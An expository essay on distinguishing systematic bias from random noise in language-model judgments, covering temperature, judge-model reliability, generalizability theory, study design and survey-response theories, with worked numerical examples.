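# Telling systematic bias from random inconsistency in the judgments of language models

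## What counts as bias and what counts as noise in a model's answers

In statistics, bias is error in a consistent direction and noise is random scatter. Psychology and metrology, the science of measurement, have long used this distinction. When researchers ask a language model which of two essays is better or whether a policy deserves support, its answers often lean one way. The lean may come from a stable tendency of the model, from how the researcher phrased or laid out the question, or from chance. The distinction between bias and noise is easier to study in a language model than in a person, because a researcher can ask the same question a thousand times and the model keeps no memory of its earlier answers. It is also easy to get wrong, because a small change in the prompt (the text sent to the model) can change the answer.

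A probe is a set of questions that tests how a model judges something. Suppose a probe consists of 100 dilemmas, each offering a choice between a plan that helps many people a little (option A) and a plan that helps a few people a lot (option B). A model answers each dilemma once and picks A 70 times.

At least four different processes would give that count. The model might have a 70% chance of choosing A on every dilemma. It might have fixed answers, A on 70 particular dilemmas and B on the other 30. It might always choose the option listed first, in a probe that happened to list A first 70 times. Or the count might come from the phrasing, if most ways of asking the question would give counts scattered around 50 and the author happened to use one that gives 70. Each process would produce different results when the researcher asks again.

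| Process | Same prompts again | New wording | Option order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted coin | About 70 A; about 42 answers change | About 70 A; about 42 answers change | About 70 A; about 42 answers change |
| Fixed answers | 70 A, on the same dilemmas | 70 A, on the same dilemmas | 70 A, on the same dilemmas |
| Pull toward the first option | 70 A, on the same dilemmas | 70 A, if the order stays | 30 A |
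| One favourable wording | 70 A, on the same dilemmas | Some other count, probably nearer 50 | 70 A |

The 42 comes from the chance that two independent tosses of the coin differ, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3. The coin and the fixed answers give the same total in every column, so a researcher needs the individual answers to tell them apart, and a single repetition is enough. Real models presumably mix all four.

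Even when a model's answers are fixed, chance still enters through the choice of dilemmas. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Another 100 questions of the same sort would typically shift each count by about 5, so the two-question gap is not reliable evidence that the second model is better.

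An *item* is one case to judge, here one dilemma, however it is worded. A *form* is one way of putting an item: its wording, option order, labels and answer format. The *lean* is the observed imbalance in answers, here 70 against 30, whatever its cause. *Repeat noise* is variation in answers to exactly the same prompt, and *form variation* is variation in answers between forms that ask the same thing. A *bias* is a directional departure from a stated reference that persists over repeats and over all the forms the claim covers. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate this persistence with a team at a shooting range whose shots all land to one side of the target, so that an onlooker could bet on where the next shot will land.

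### Answer probabilities and temperature

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. In a multiple-choice question, the answer is often a single-letter token, with a probability of perhaps 0.7 for "A" and 0.3 for "B". If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the chance of "A" depends on all the lines of reasoning it might have written, and the practical way to estimate that chance is to ask the question many times.

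A setting called temperature changes the token probabilities before the software draws a token. *Temperature*, a short guide for newcomers, describes it as a dial that sharpens the distribution toward the most likely token at low values and flattens it at high values. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, T = 1 leaves them unchanged, and T = 0.5 raises the 0.7 to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1.

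Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes most repeat noise, but it can also exaggerate a lean. A model that answers like a weighted coin, with a 70% chance of A on every dilemma, chooses A on all 100 at temperature zero. Its measured lean grows from 70% to 100%, though the underlying probabilities haven't changed. An item at 51% also becomes indistinguishable from an item at 99%. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that temperature zero hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. Averaging over many samples reduces the noise without shifting the mean, so I think it is the safer default whenever the size of a lean matters.

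Some repeat noise remains even at temperature zero, where results "will not be fully deterministic", according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured this noise in four judge models, which are language models that grade or compare the outputs of other models. Each judge compared the same pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero, and the share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge. The suspected causes, which Ayyagari did not isolate, are rounding differences when a server processes many requests together, routing inside the model that depends on other users' requests, and differences in hardware. Researchers cannot control the temperature of some newer models. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*,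 so its repeat noise has to be measured and averaged out.

Form variation differs from temperature because a new wording changes the model's probabilities themselves, while temperature affects how an answer is drawn from them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Repeated runs of identical prompts had a kappa of 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Paraphrased prompts averaged 0.40 at a temperature near zero. Rewording the instructions therefore seems to have reduced these judges' agreement about as much as raising the temperature did, though the comparison is rough because the repeated runs used a smaller sample than the paraphrase tests.

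### Error, and the reference that bias needs

Squared error splits exactly into a part due to bias and a part due to scatter:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose an essay deserves a 6 out of 10, and a model grades it five times, giving 7, 8, 9, 8 and 8. The average is 8, so the bias is 2 and its square is 4. The variance is 0.4. The squared errors against the true score are 1, 4, 9, 4 and 4, which average 4.4, the sum of the squared bias and the variance. A second model gives 3, 9, 6, 4 and 8. Its average is 6, so it has no bias, but its mean squared error is 5.2, higher than the first model's 4.4.

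The variance in this sum can be calculated from the answers alone, but calculating the bias also requires the 6. The JCGM, a joint committee of international standards bodies, makes the same distinction in the official vocabulary of measurement it maintains. It defines random error as a departure from the average of endless repeats, and systematic error as a departure from a reference outside the repeats, which can be a true value, a measurement standard or a value fixed by convention.

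The weighted coin's bias and mean squared error depend on the reference value we compare its answers with, even though the answers themselves stay the same. If we count A as 1 and B as 0, the variance on each dilemma is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If B is correct, the bias is 0.7 and the mean squared error is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. If A is correct, the bias is −0.3 and the error is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. If we have reason to expect an even split, the bias is 0.2 and the error is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25.

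Where correct answers exist, they are the obvious reference. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used them in *The Hot Mess of AI* to measure what fraction of a model's error is variance. For the coin, that fraction is 30% if B is correct and 70% if A is. In the models they tested, the fraction rose with longer reasoning. Open-ended safety questions had no target answer, so bias was not well defined and they reported only how much the answers varied.

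Moral dilemmas and opinion questions mostly lack a correct answer too, and nothing about them makes a 50–50 split the right result. A model that picks A 70 times may give more weight to helping many people. A symmetry can supply a better reference. Swapping the printed order of two options should not change which plan the model picks, so any pull toward the first position counts as bias, whatever the right answer may be. The size of that pull differs greatly between models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), changing the position altered 37 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

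Agreement between equivalent questions can also serve as a reference for measuring bias. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), paired neutral survey questions with versions altered in ways known to sway people, such as opening with "Wouldn't you agree". They drew 50 answers to each version and measured the change in a stated direction, with zero as the reference. All nine models also shifted significantly on some changes that do not sway people, such as typing errors. A gap between two versions shows that the model answers them differently, but not which version, if either, gives its real opinion.

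### How the claim draws the line

Suppose the researcher in the favourable-wording example tries ten wordings of the same question. The counts of A are 70, 38, 55, 46, 61, 42, 30, 52, 58 and 48, with a mean of 50, and each wording gives the same count whenever the researcher repeats it.

Whether the extra 20 A answers from the first wording are bias or noise depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that this wording yields more A answers than equivalent wordings do, the 20 is bias, because it has a direction and a reference and recurs on every run. If the claim is that the model favours option A, the 20 is noise, since it is one draw from a spread across wordings with a standard deviation of about 11. Repeating the first wording a thousand times would confirm the 70 but would not bring the estimate closer to 50. Averaging over five randomly chosen wordings would cut the standard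 deviation of the estimate to about 5.

NIST, the US standards agency, cautions in *Classification of Components of Uncertainty* that a "random" component of uncertainty may become "systematic", and vice versa, when the quantity is used differently in the measurement. The corresponding mistake in psychology and linguistics is the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces to a 1973 paper by Clark. A researcher tests a few words or sentences, treats them as the whole language, and reports as general an effect that holds only for that sample.

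Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. If they take one answer per wording, the answers will differ even if the wording has no effect, because a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each altered prompt once, so they treat their estimate of the variation due to prompts as an upper bound.

Messing makes the choice by asking what the researcher wants to generalise to. Items and wordings count as random draws, since the conclusion should hold for others that might have been used. The model and the temperature count as fixed, since people usually pick a judge model on purpose and don't mean to generalise to all models. This seems right for most probes, but a claim can also concern a feature that many wordings share, for instance that "Wouldn't you agree" raises agreement. The feature is then fixed and the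 rest of the sentence is random, so testing the claim requires several sentences with the feature and several without it.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein worked out a finer division of noise for human professionals in their book *Noise* (2021). They had in mind organisations in which any of several people might handle a case, such as courts, hospitals and insurers. As Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarise it, system noise is the total unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be identical, and it splits in the same way as error does:

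system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is the difference between judges' averages, as when one judge is harsher on average than another. Pattern noise is the disagreement about particular cases that remains after accounting for those averages. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from temporary circumstances such as fatigue.

If one language model grades two essays 8 and 6 and another grades them 5 and 5, the 2-point difference between their averages, 7 and 5, is level noise. The models also differ in how they rank the essays. The first scores one essay 2 points above the other while the second scores them equally, which is pattern noise. If the first model returns 7 and 7 on a second run with the same prompt, some of the apparent pattern noise was occasion noise, which for a language model is repeat noise.

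Measurements suggest that these parts can differ a good deal in size. Messing had three judge models rate 141 responses for safety. Differences between the judges' averages made up 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements between judges over particular responses made up another 16.7%. Repeat noise was large on single responses but made up under 0.5% of the variance in the overall score, where it averages out. Repeat noise also varies by judge. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) used three small open models to score translations, and the standard deviation from sampling was 0.072 for one judge and 0.346 for another.

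Form variation does not fit exactly into the categories of noise used for human judges. It resembles occasion noise because the wording, like a judge's mood, should not affect the answer. But a researcher can repeat a wording exactly, which is not possible with a mood. It may be more useful to treat each combination of model and wording as a separate judge. A wording that makes the model choose A more often across all the dilemmas then adds level noise, and a wording that changes the answers on only some dilemmas adds pattern noise.

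The meaning of "bias" also depends on the scheme. For an organisation that might assign a case to any of its judges, bias is the average error across all of them, and one judge's harshness contributes to level noise. A researcher studying a single model would call the same harshness that model's bias.

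## Reliability and the sources of variation in answers

A person who takes the same test twice rarely gets the same score, so psychologists had to deal with noisy measurements long before language models existed. Their classical test theory starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that a person would get over endless repetitions of the test, and the error is whatever makes one sitting differ from that average. It follows that the variance of observed scores is the sum of the other two variances. *Reliability* is the share that comes from true scores:

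reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose a judge model grades a large batch of essays. If the true scores have a variance of 4 and repeat noise has a variance of 1, reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. Researchers can't observe true scores directly, but they can estimate this ratio by having the model grade the batch twice and correlating the two sets of grades.

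The term "true score" is misleading here because a true score in classical test theory includes bias. In the earlier grading example, an essay deserved a 6 and the model's grades averaged 8, so its true score is 8, including the bias of 2 points. If the model adds 2 points to every essay, the variance of the true scores stays at 4 and reliability stays at 0.80. A bias that differs between essays can even raise reliability. If the model gives longer essays higher grades, and length is unrelated to quality, the variance of the true scores might grow from 4 to 5. Reliability then rises to 5/6, or 0.83, although the grades have got worse.

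### Reliability against validity

Validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested the validity and reliability of 21 judge models, using about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero. They measured test-retest agreement by sending the same pairs of answers three to five times. They measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and recording how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half.

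Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, had both the highest test-retest agreement in the study (0.992) and the largest position bias of all 21 judges (0.192). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern less strongly, with an agreement of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

This follows from the definition of a true score, which includes any bias toward the first answer that recurs on every run, though Norman and colleagues call it a paradox. Qwen 3 8B was also inaccurate despite its consistency. On JudgeBench, a benchmark whose pairs have objectively correct verdicts, its kappa with those verdicts was 0.289, the third lowest in the study.

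Averaging many judgments can raise reliability much more than validity. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, compared judge models with three human experts on machine-written summaries. Going from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts' consensus only from 0.60 to 0.71. The judges identified between 23% and 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with 19% expected from guessing.

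Agreement between different models is also weak evidence of validity, because models can share a bias. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other than with the ratings of trained human observers. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in how far the ratings were from the pupils' actual learning gains, so most of that variation would have remained whichever model or prompt they had picked. Combining the models' ratings made the match with learning gains worse.

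### Coefficients that describe the test items

Some reliability coefficients need only one run and no answer key, which makes them attractive for checking judge models. Zhu (2026) examined three of them in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether short science answers contained each of the ten points on a checklist. Zhu had built the answers from the checklists, so the correct verdicts were known. The model returned usable verdicts for 180 of the 210 answers and got 4.7% of the individual points wrong.

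The best known of the three coefficients is KR-20, named after Kuder and Richardson. It is high when answers that contain one point tend to contain the others as well:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

K is the number of points on the checklist and p is the share of answers that contain a given point. Zhu computed a KR-20 of 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors.

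The formula shows why even a perfect scorer gets a low KR-20. The correct totals had a variance of 4.67, and each point appeared in about 55% of the answers, so the variances of the ten points sum to about 2.47. KR-20 for the correct scores is therefore 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52. This low value reflects the set of answers rather than the judge's accuracy. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality.

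The near-exact match was partly luck. The same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in particular answers, and KR-20 cannot distinguish clustered errors from real differences between answers. KR-20 also does not detect the judge's clear bias toward leniency. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

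People can mistake the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy for the share of pass-or-fail decisions that are correct. With a pass mark of five points, the judge's decisions were correct for 92.8% of answers. The dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60 for the judge and would have been 0.54 for error-free verdicts. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which concerns whether an answer would get the same result on a new sample of checklist points, was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for error-free verdicts.

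Zhu recommends reporting every such coefficient next to the value it takes when computed from the correct verdicts, which he calls a gold-computed null. The study covers one judge and 13 usable questions, so the exact figures are rough, but the main argument depends on the formulas, not the sample. Moral dilemmas and opinion questions have no correct verdicts from which to compute this null, so a researcher can learn about the judge only by varying something about how it judges, such as the wording of its instructions.

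### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory puts all error into a single term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, divides it by source. Each source of variation, such as the wording, the rater or the occasion, is a *facet*. The researcher uses a crossed design, putting every item in every wording and running each combination more than once. An answer is then a sum of five parts:

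answer = overall mean + item effect + wording effect + item-by-wording effect + repeat noise

The item effect is the model's tendency to choose A on a particular dilemma, whatever the wording. The wording effect applies equally to all dilemmas, while the item-by-wording effect applies only to some. If each wording counts as a separate judge, the wording effect is level noise and the item-by-wording effect is pattern noise. The variance of each effect is a *variance component*.

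Suppose a probe codes A as 1 and B as 0 and has these components:

| Source | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.10 | 50% |
| Wording | 0.02 | 10% |
| Item-by-wording | 0.03 | 15% |
| Repeat | 0.05 | 25% |

The total of 0.20 is expected for a model that chooses A about 72% of the time, since 0.72 × 0.28 is about 0.20.

A researcher estimates the components by subtraction. Runs of the same prompt differ only because of repeat noise, so the variance among them gives the 0.05. The average answers for different wordings vary because of the wordings themselves and because the other effects do not fully average out. With 50 items and two repeats, the expected variance of those averages is 0.02 + 0.03/50 + 0.05/100 = 0.0211. Subtracting the last two terms leaves the wording component.

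The components can then predict the precision of any other design. If the aim is to rank the dilemmas by how strongly the model favours A, the item component is the signal. Every dilemma appears in the same wordings, so a wording that adds A answers everywhere does not affect the ranking. What remains is the *relative error*. For five wordings and two repeats it is:

0.03/5 + 0.05/10 = 0.011

The coefficient for ranking items is the signal divided by the signal plus error, 0.10/0.111, or about 0.90. If the goal is to measure how strongly the model favours A on each dilemma, the wording effect also counts as error. The *absolute error* is then 0.011 + 0.02/5 = 0.015, and the coefficient falls to 0.10/0.115, or about 0.87.

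Many probes aim at the overall lean, and the calculation changes again. The item component now counts as error, because the dilemmas are themselves a sample. With 50 items, five wordings and two repeats, the variance of the overall lean is:

0.10/50 + 0.02/5 + 0.03/250 + 0.05/500 = 0.0020 + 0.0040 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0062

The standard error of the lean is the square root of its variance, about 0.08, so a measured lean of 72% has a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 87%. Wording contributes almost two-thirds of the lean's variance, and items contribute most of the rest. Repeat noise makes up a quarter of the variance of a single answer but under 2% of the variance of the lean.

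### How many items, wordings and repeats to use

The same components give the standard error of the lean under other designs:

| Items | Wordings | Repeats | Calls to the model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2 | 500 | 0.079 |
| 50 | 5 | 20 | 5,000 | 0.078 |
| 200 | 5 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 500 | 0.151 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 500 | 0.072 |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 500 | 0.064 |

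Using ten times as many repeats hardly changes the result. For a fixed number of calls, the best design for measuring a lean always uses one repeat, because the repeat term depends only on the total number of calls, while the other terms shrink with more items or wordings. The best ratio of items to wordings equals the ratio of their variance components. Here that ratio is 0.10/0.02, or 5, so the best use of 500 calls is 50 items and 10 wordings.

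Anand reached a similar result with real variance components for benchmarks scored by judge models. The best split of 120 calls per system was 30 items, four judges and one run, and the best split of 1,080 was 108 items, ten judges and one run. Messing found sharply diminishing returns in the safety ratings. Compared with one wording and one judge, using three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the one-wording, one-judge design.

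Some repeats are still necessary, because a single run gives no estimate of repeat noise. With one answer per combination of item and wording, the item-by-wording effect and repeat noise merge into one component of 0.08, though the standard error of the lean is still correct. A sensible plan is a small pilot with several repeats, followed by a main study with one answer per combination. Each repeat must also be a newly generated answer. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made repeat noise appear to be zero.

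Repeats are more valuable when a researcher compares two models on the same questions. Differences in difficulty between questions then largely cancel, so repeat noise makes up more of the remaining variation. Wang found that researchers can detect differences several times smaller with this pairing than without it, especially where repeat noise is larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Repeats also help when the claim concerns a single dilemma, since there are no other dilemmas to average over.

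The design with a single wording is the most harmful in the table, and its error is the easiest to miss. A researcher who calculated the standard error from the spread across its 50 items would get about 0.05, when the correct figure is 0.15. Messing found gaps of this size in his safety and political-ideology applications, where the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. More data made the problem worse on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for one judge and one wording.

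### What published decompositions found

The share of variance due to wording depends on which variance a study divides up. *Brittlebench*, by Romanou and colleagues, divides the variance of single answers. They altered benchmark questions in ways that should not change the correct answer, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos, stray quotation marks or extra context, and recorded whether each model answered each version correctly. The item part was the variance between questions in average accuracy, and the prompt part was all variation within a question.

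The prompt part was about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Because each version was run only once, this part combines wording, item-by-wording and repeat noise. In the worked example, these three also make up half of the variance (0.10 out of 0.20), but wording alone is only a tenth. The prompt part can therefore be half of the variance even when wording has little effect on the average.

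Messing divides the variance of the overall score instead. For MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, he crossed 200 questions with four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all the terms involving wording accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings. In *Brittlebench*, MMLU was one of the benchmarks where the prompt's share exceeded half. The different denominators probably explain some of this contrast, and the kind of alteration explains some more, since Messing used no typing errors or stray punctuation. He found that wording mattered more in judgments of safety, where the answers are less clear-cut. Differences in how wording affected the three judges accounted for 12.4% of the variance.

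The study by Anand shows an error that more items cannot remove. It crossed 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) with several sets of items, nine judge models and three runs, for about 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5. The aim was to rank the systems, so differences between systems are the signal. A judge model may consistently favour certain systems, and it will do so on every new item. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

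ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

For open-ended questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60. Adding a second judge would halve the system-by-judge term and raise the ceiling to 0.75. When the judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to about 0.99, though this introduced a position bias. A probe that compares several models using one wording has the same weakness as a benchmark that uses one judge. If the wording draws more A answers from one of the models, it will keep doing so no matter how many dilemmas the researcher adds.

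In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) measured how much scores depend on the choice of model when the text and prompt stay the same. Seven models from different developers scored 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer questions from financial analysts, on 13 measures such as sentiment and political risk. On average, differences between the calls explained 34.4% of the variance in scores. Differences between the models' average scores explained 33.4%, and the remaining 32.2% came from models disagreeing about particular calls. Each model scored each call only once, at temperature zero, so that last part also includes any random variation between runs of the same model.

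Differences between calls explained 74% of the variance for sentiment but only 13% for integrity. For the average score of all seven models, the coefficient was 0.84 for ranking calls and 0.72 for absolute levels. Uncertainty had one of the largest gaps, with 0.90 for ranking and 0.65 for levels. The models largely agreed on which managers sounded more uncertain, but not on how uncertain each one sounded. Conclusions about the size of a bias require agreement on levels, which appears to be harder to get.

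### Whether hand-picked wordings count as a random sample

The standard error of 0.08 assumes that the five wordings are a random sample from some larger set. In practice the researcher usually writes them, or asks a language model to, and there is no list of all possible wordings to draw from. Generalizability theory requires only that the wordings be exchangeable with the others the claim covers, which is a weaker condition than random sampling. It means that there is no reason in advance to expect these wordings to give a higher or lower count of A than the others.

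Messing turns this into a practical condition that the wordings must keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. He excluded one of his own MMLU wordings for failing it. That wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many replies. If he had kept it and marked the truncated replies as wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

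Wordings can meet this condition and still be a poor sample. Versions written by one person may all reflect the same habits, which makes the wording component look too small. Paraphrases from a language model may also be too uniform. Romanou and colleagues suggest this partly explains why paraphrasing did so little harm in their tests. Even the worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the worst word-level change, such as typing errors. A researcher who picks wordings because they look likely to cause trouble will overestimate the component for ordinary use.

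A small sample is also imprecise even when it is random. A variance estimated from k independent draws has a relative standard error of about √(2/(k − 1)), which is 100% for three wordings, 71% for five and 47% for ten. Zhu simulated studies with 210 answers and three wordings. The estimated wording component averaged 0.177, close to its true value, but its standard deviation across studies was 0.183. Few studies use enough wordings to do much better. An exception is *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which crossed 40 items with 48 prompts, both option orders and four repeats. With 48 prompts, the relative standard error would be about 21%.

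Alternatively, the researcher can treat the wordings as fixed and limit the claim to them. In the worked example, this removes the wording term of 0.004 and reduces the standard error of the lean from 0.079 to 0.047. Treating the wordings as fixed is legitimate if the claim is about those five wordings, for example because a company uses them in its product. Features with only a few possible values, such as the order of two options, should also be treated as fixed, because the researcher can include every value instead of sampling.

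Most claims about what a model favours cover more than the wordings tested, so treating hand-picked wordings as random is usually the better approximation. Hardy and Kim treated their prompting strategies as random draws. The approximation is easier to defend if the researcher states beforehand which wordings the claim covers, produces many of them by a fixed rule and picks some at random. Results can depend heavily on how the set a claim covers is defined. When Anand dropped three of the nine judges, including an outdated one and a deliberately weak one, the ceiling for MT-Bench rose from 0.60 to 0.80, although the questions were the same.

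## What random answering would look like

A null model is an exact description of how answers would be generated if the suspected bias were absent, for example by tossing a coin for each one. The researcher works out how often this process would produce each possible result and compares that with the language model's answers.

### Uniform guessing and the binomial test

The simplest null model is uniform guessing, in which every option has the same chance on every item and no answer depends on another. In the probe of 100 dilemmas, the count of A would then average 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The observed count of 70 is four standard deviations above that average. By a two-sided binomial test, guessing would produce a count of at least 70 or at most 30 about once in 13,000 probes.

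This rules out uniform guessing but very little else. A model could give 70 A answers because it picks A at random 70% of the time, because its answers are fixed, because it favours the first option, or because the particular wording favours A. The test gives the same result in each case.

The test can also wrongly reject guessing when the answers are not independent, as the test requires. Suppose the 100 questions are 20 dilemmas, each in five paraphrases, and the model picks a side at random for each dilemma but keeps to it across the paraphrases. The model then makes only 20 independent guesses. A count of 70 answers means 14 dilemmas out of 20, and chance gives a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

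A count near 50 could come from guessing or from fixed answers that happen to favour A on half of the dilemmas. Asking again separates the two cases, because fixed answers stay the same while about half of guesses change. With k options, guesses change 1 − 1/k of the time, which is 86% for a seven-point scale, so the number of options matters when judging whether answers are as unstable as guesses.

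A null model is more useful when it removes only the suspected bias. To test for position bias, the researcher can assume only that the printed order of the plans makes no difference, and allow a preference of any strength for either plan. A language model that chooses plan A 70% of the time in either order fits this null model, although it fails the test for uniform guessing.

### Converse's guessers and Achen's vague questions

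Survey researchers argued about random answers long before language models existed. Interviewers asked a panel of American voters the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and the answers correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5 from one interview to the next. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the "black-and-white" model that Philip Converse proposed in 1964 to explain this. In that model, some people hold a real opinion that never changes, and everyone else has no opinion and picks an answer at random, perhaps to be polite or to hide their ignorance.

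Suppose 65 of 100 people take the same side in the first two interviews and 35 change sides. Guessers change half the time, so 35 changes imply 70 guessers, which leaves 30 people with real opinions. The model then predicts the third interview. The 35 who changed must all be guessers, so their third answers should be unrelated to their second. The 65 who didn't change are 30 people with opinions and 35 guessers who repeated their answer by chance, so if the two sides are equally popular, their second and third answers should correlate at 30/65, or 0.46.

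Converse made this kind of prediction for the real panel. It was almost exactly right for a question on power and housing and close for the other questions, where he attributed the difference to a small group who had really changed their minds. Under the model, up to 80% of people had no real position on some issues.

Achen (1975) instead assumed that voters have stable attitudes but that the questions and answer categories are too vague to record them accurately. He estimated the size of this measurement error and concluded that it explained nearly all of the inconsistency in Converse's data. On this view, small errors in everyone's answers can produce the inconsistency without anyone guessing.

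The two accounts are harder to tell apart than they seem. The table compares them with a third, real change of opinion, with all three set to match the same first two interviews. In the noisy-attitudes column, everyone has a fixed side and gives the matching answer 77% of the time. In the real-change column, everyone has a 35% chance of switching sides between interviews.

| Prediction | Guessers and fixed opinions | Noisy attitudes | Real change |
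|---|---|---|---|
| Same side in interviews 1 and 2 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Same side in interviews 1 and 3 | 65% | 65% | 55% |
| Of those who changed sides, share who keep the new side in interview 3 | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Same side in three interviews | 48% | 48% | 42% |
| Same side in four interviews | 39% | 36% | 27% |

Converse's test is good evidence against real change, because people who had really changed their minds would tend to stay on their new side. The four-year correlations in the panel were also typically as high as the two-year ones, when real change should have made them lower. But for questions with two sides, three interviews are not enough to distinguish guessing from noisy attitudes. For example, among people who say yes 77% of the time, switches from yes to no are as common as switches from no to yes. In the third interview, 23% of those who switched to no and 77% of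 those who switched to yes keep their new side, which averages to 50%, the same as for guessers. The predictions begin to differ only at the fourth interview, by about three percentage points.

Smith objected to both sides' definitions. He argued that Converse drew a sharp line between having an attitude and not having one, where there is probably a continuum. He also argued that Converse's critics assumed their conclusion by defining attitudes as stable, so that any variation in the answers had to count as error.

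### Answers drawn from mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued that most people carry conflicting considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other, rather than one attitude on each issue. A question brings a few of these to mind, partly by chance and partly because of what the person has thought about recently, and the answer is an average of them. One teacher in their data wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education.

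In their main example, 80% of a person's considerations are liberal and 20% are conservative. If only one comes to mind each time, the person's answers in two interviews differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If five come to mind and the majority decides, the answer is liberal 94% of the time and the two answers differ 11% of the time. People who think more about politics should therefore give steadier answers. Early studies did not find this, but later ones that measured political knowledge with factual tests did.

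The three accounts predict different patterns of instability. If Converse was right, instability should be concentrated among people who know little about the issue. If Achen was right, clearer questions should reduce it. If Zaller and Feldman were right, it should be greatest among people who see considerations on both sides, and researchers should be able to push answers in a chosen direction through the questions they ask earlier.

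Some evidence supports the last of these. Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey that asked people to explain their answers and repeated the questions a month later. Depending on the question, 87% to 96% of people whose explanations all favored the same side gave the same answer both times, compared with 50% to 59% of people whose explanations were evenly split, though the evenly split groups had only 7 to 11 members. In an older experiment, only 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% would if the interviewer had first asked whether Russia should admit American ones. Neither a vague question nor pure guessing would explain a shift that large in one direction.

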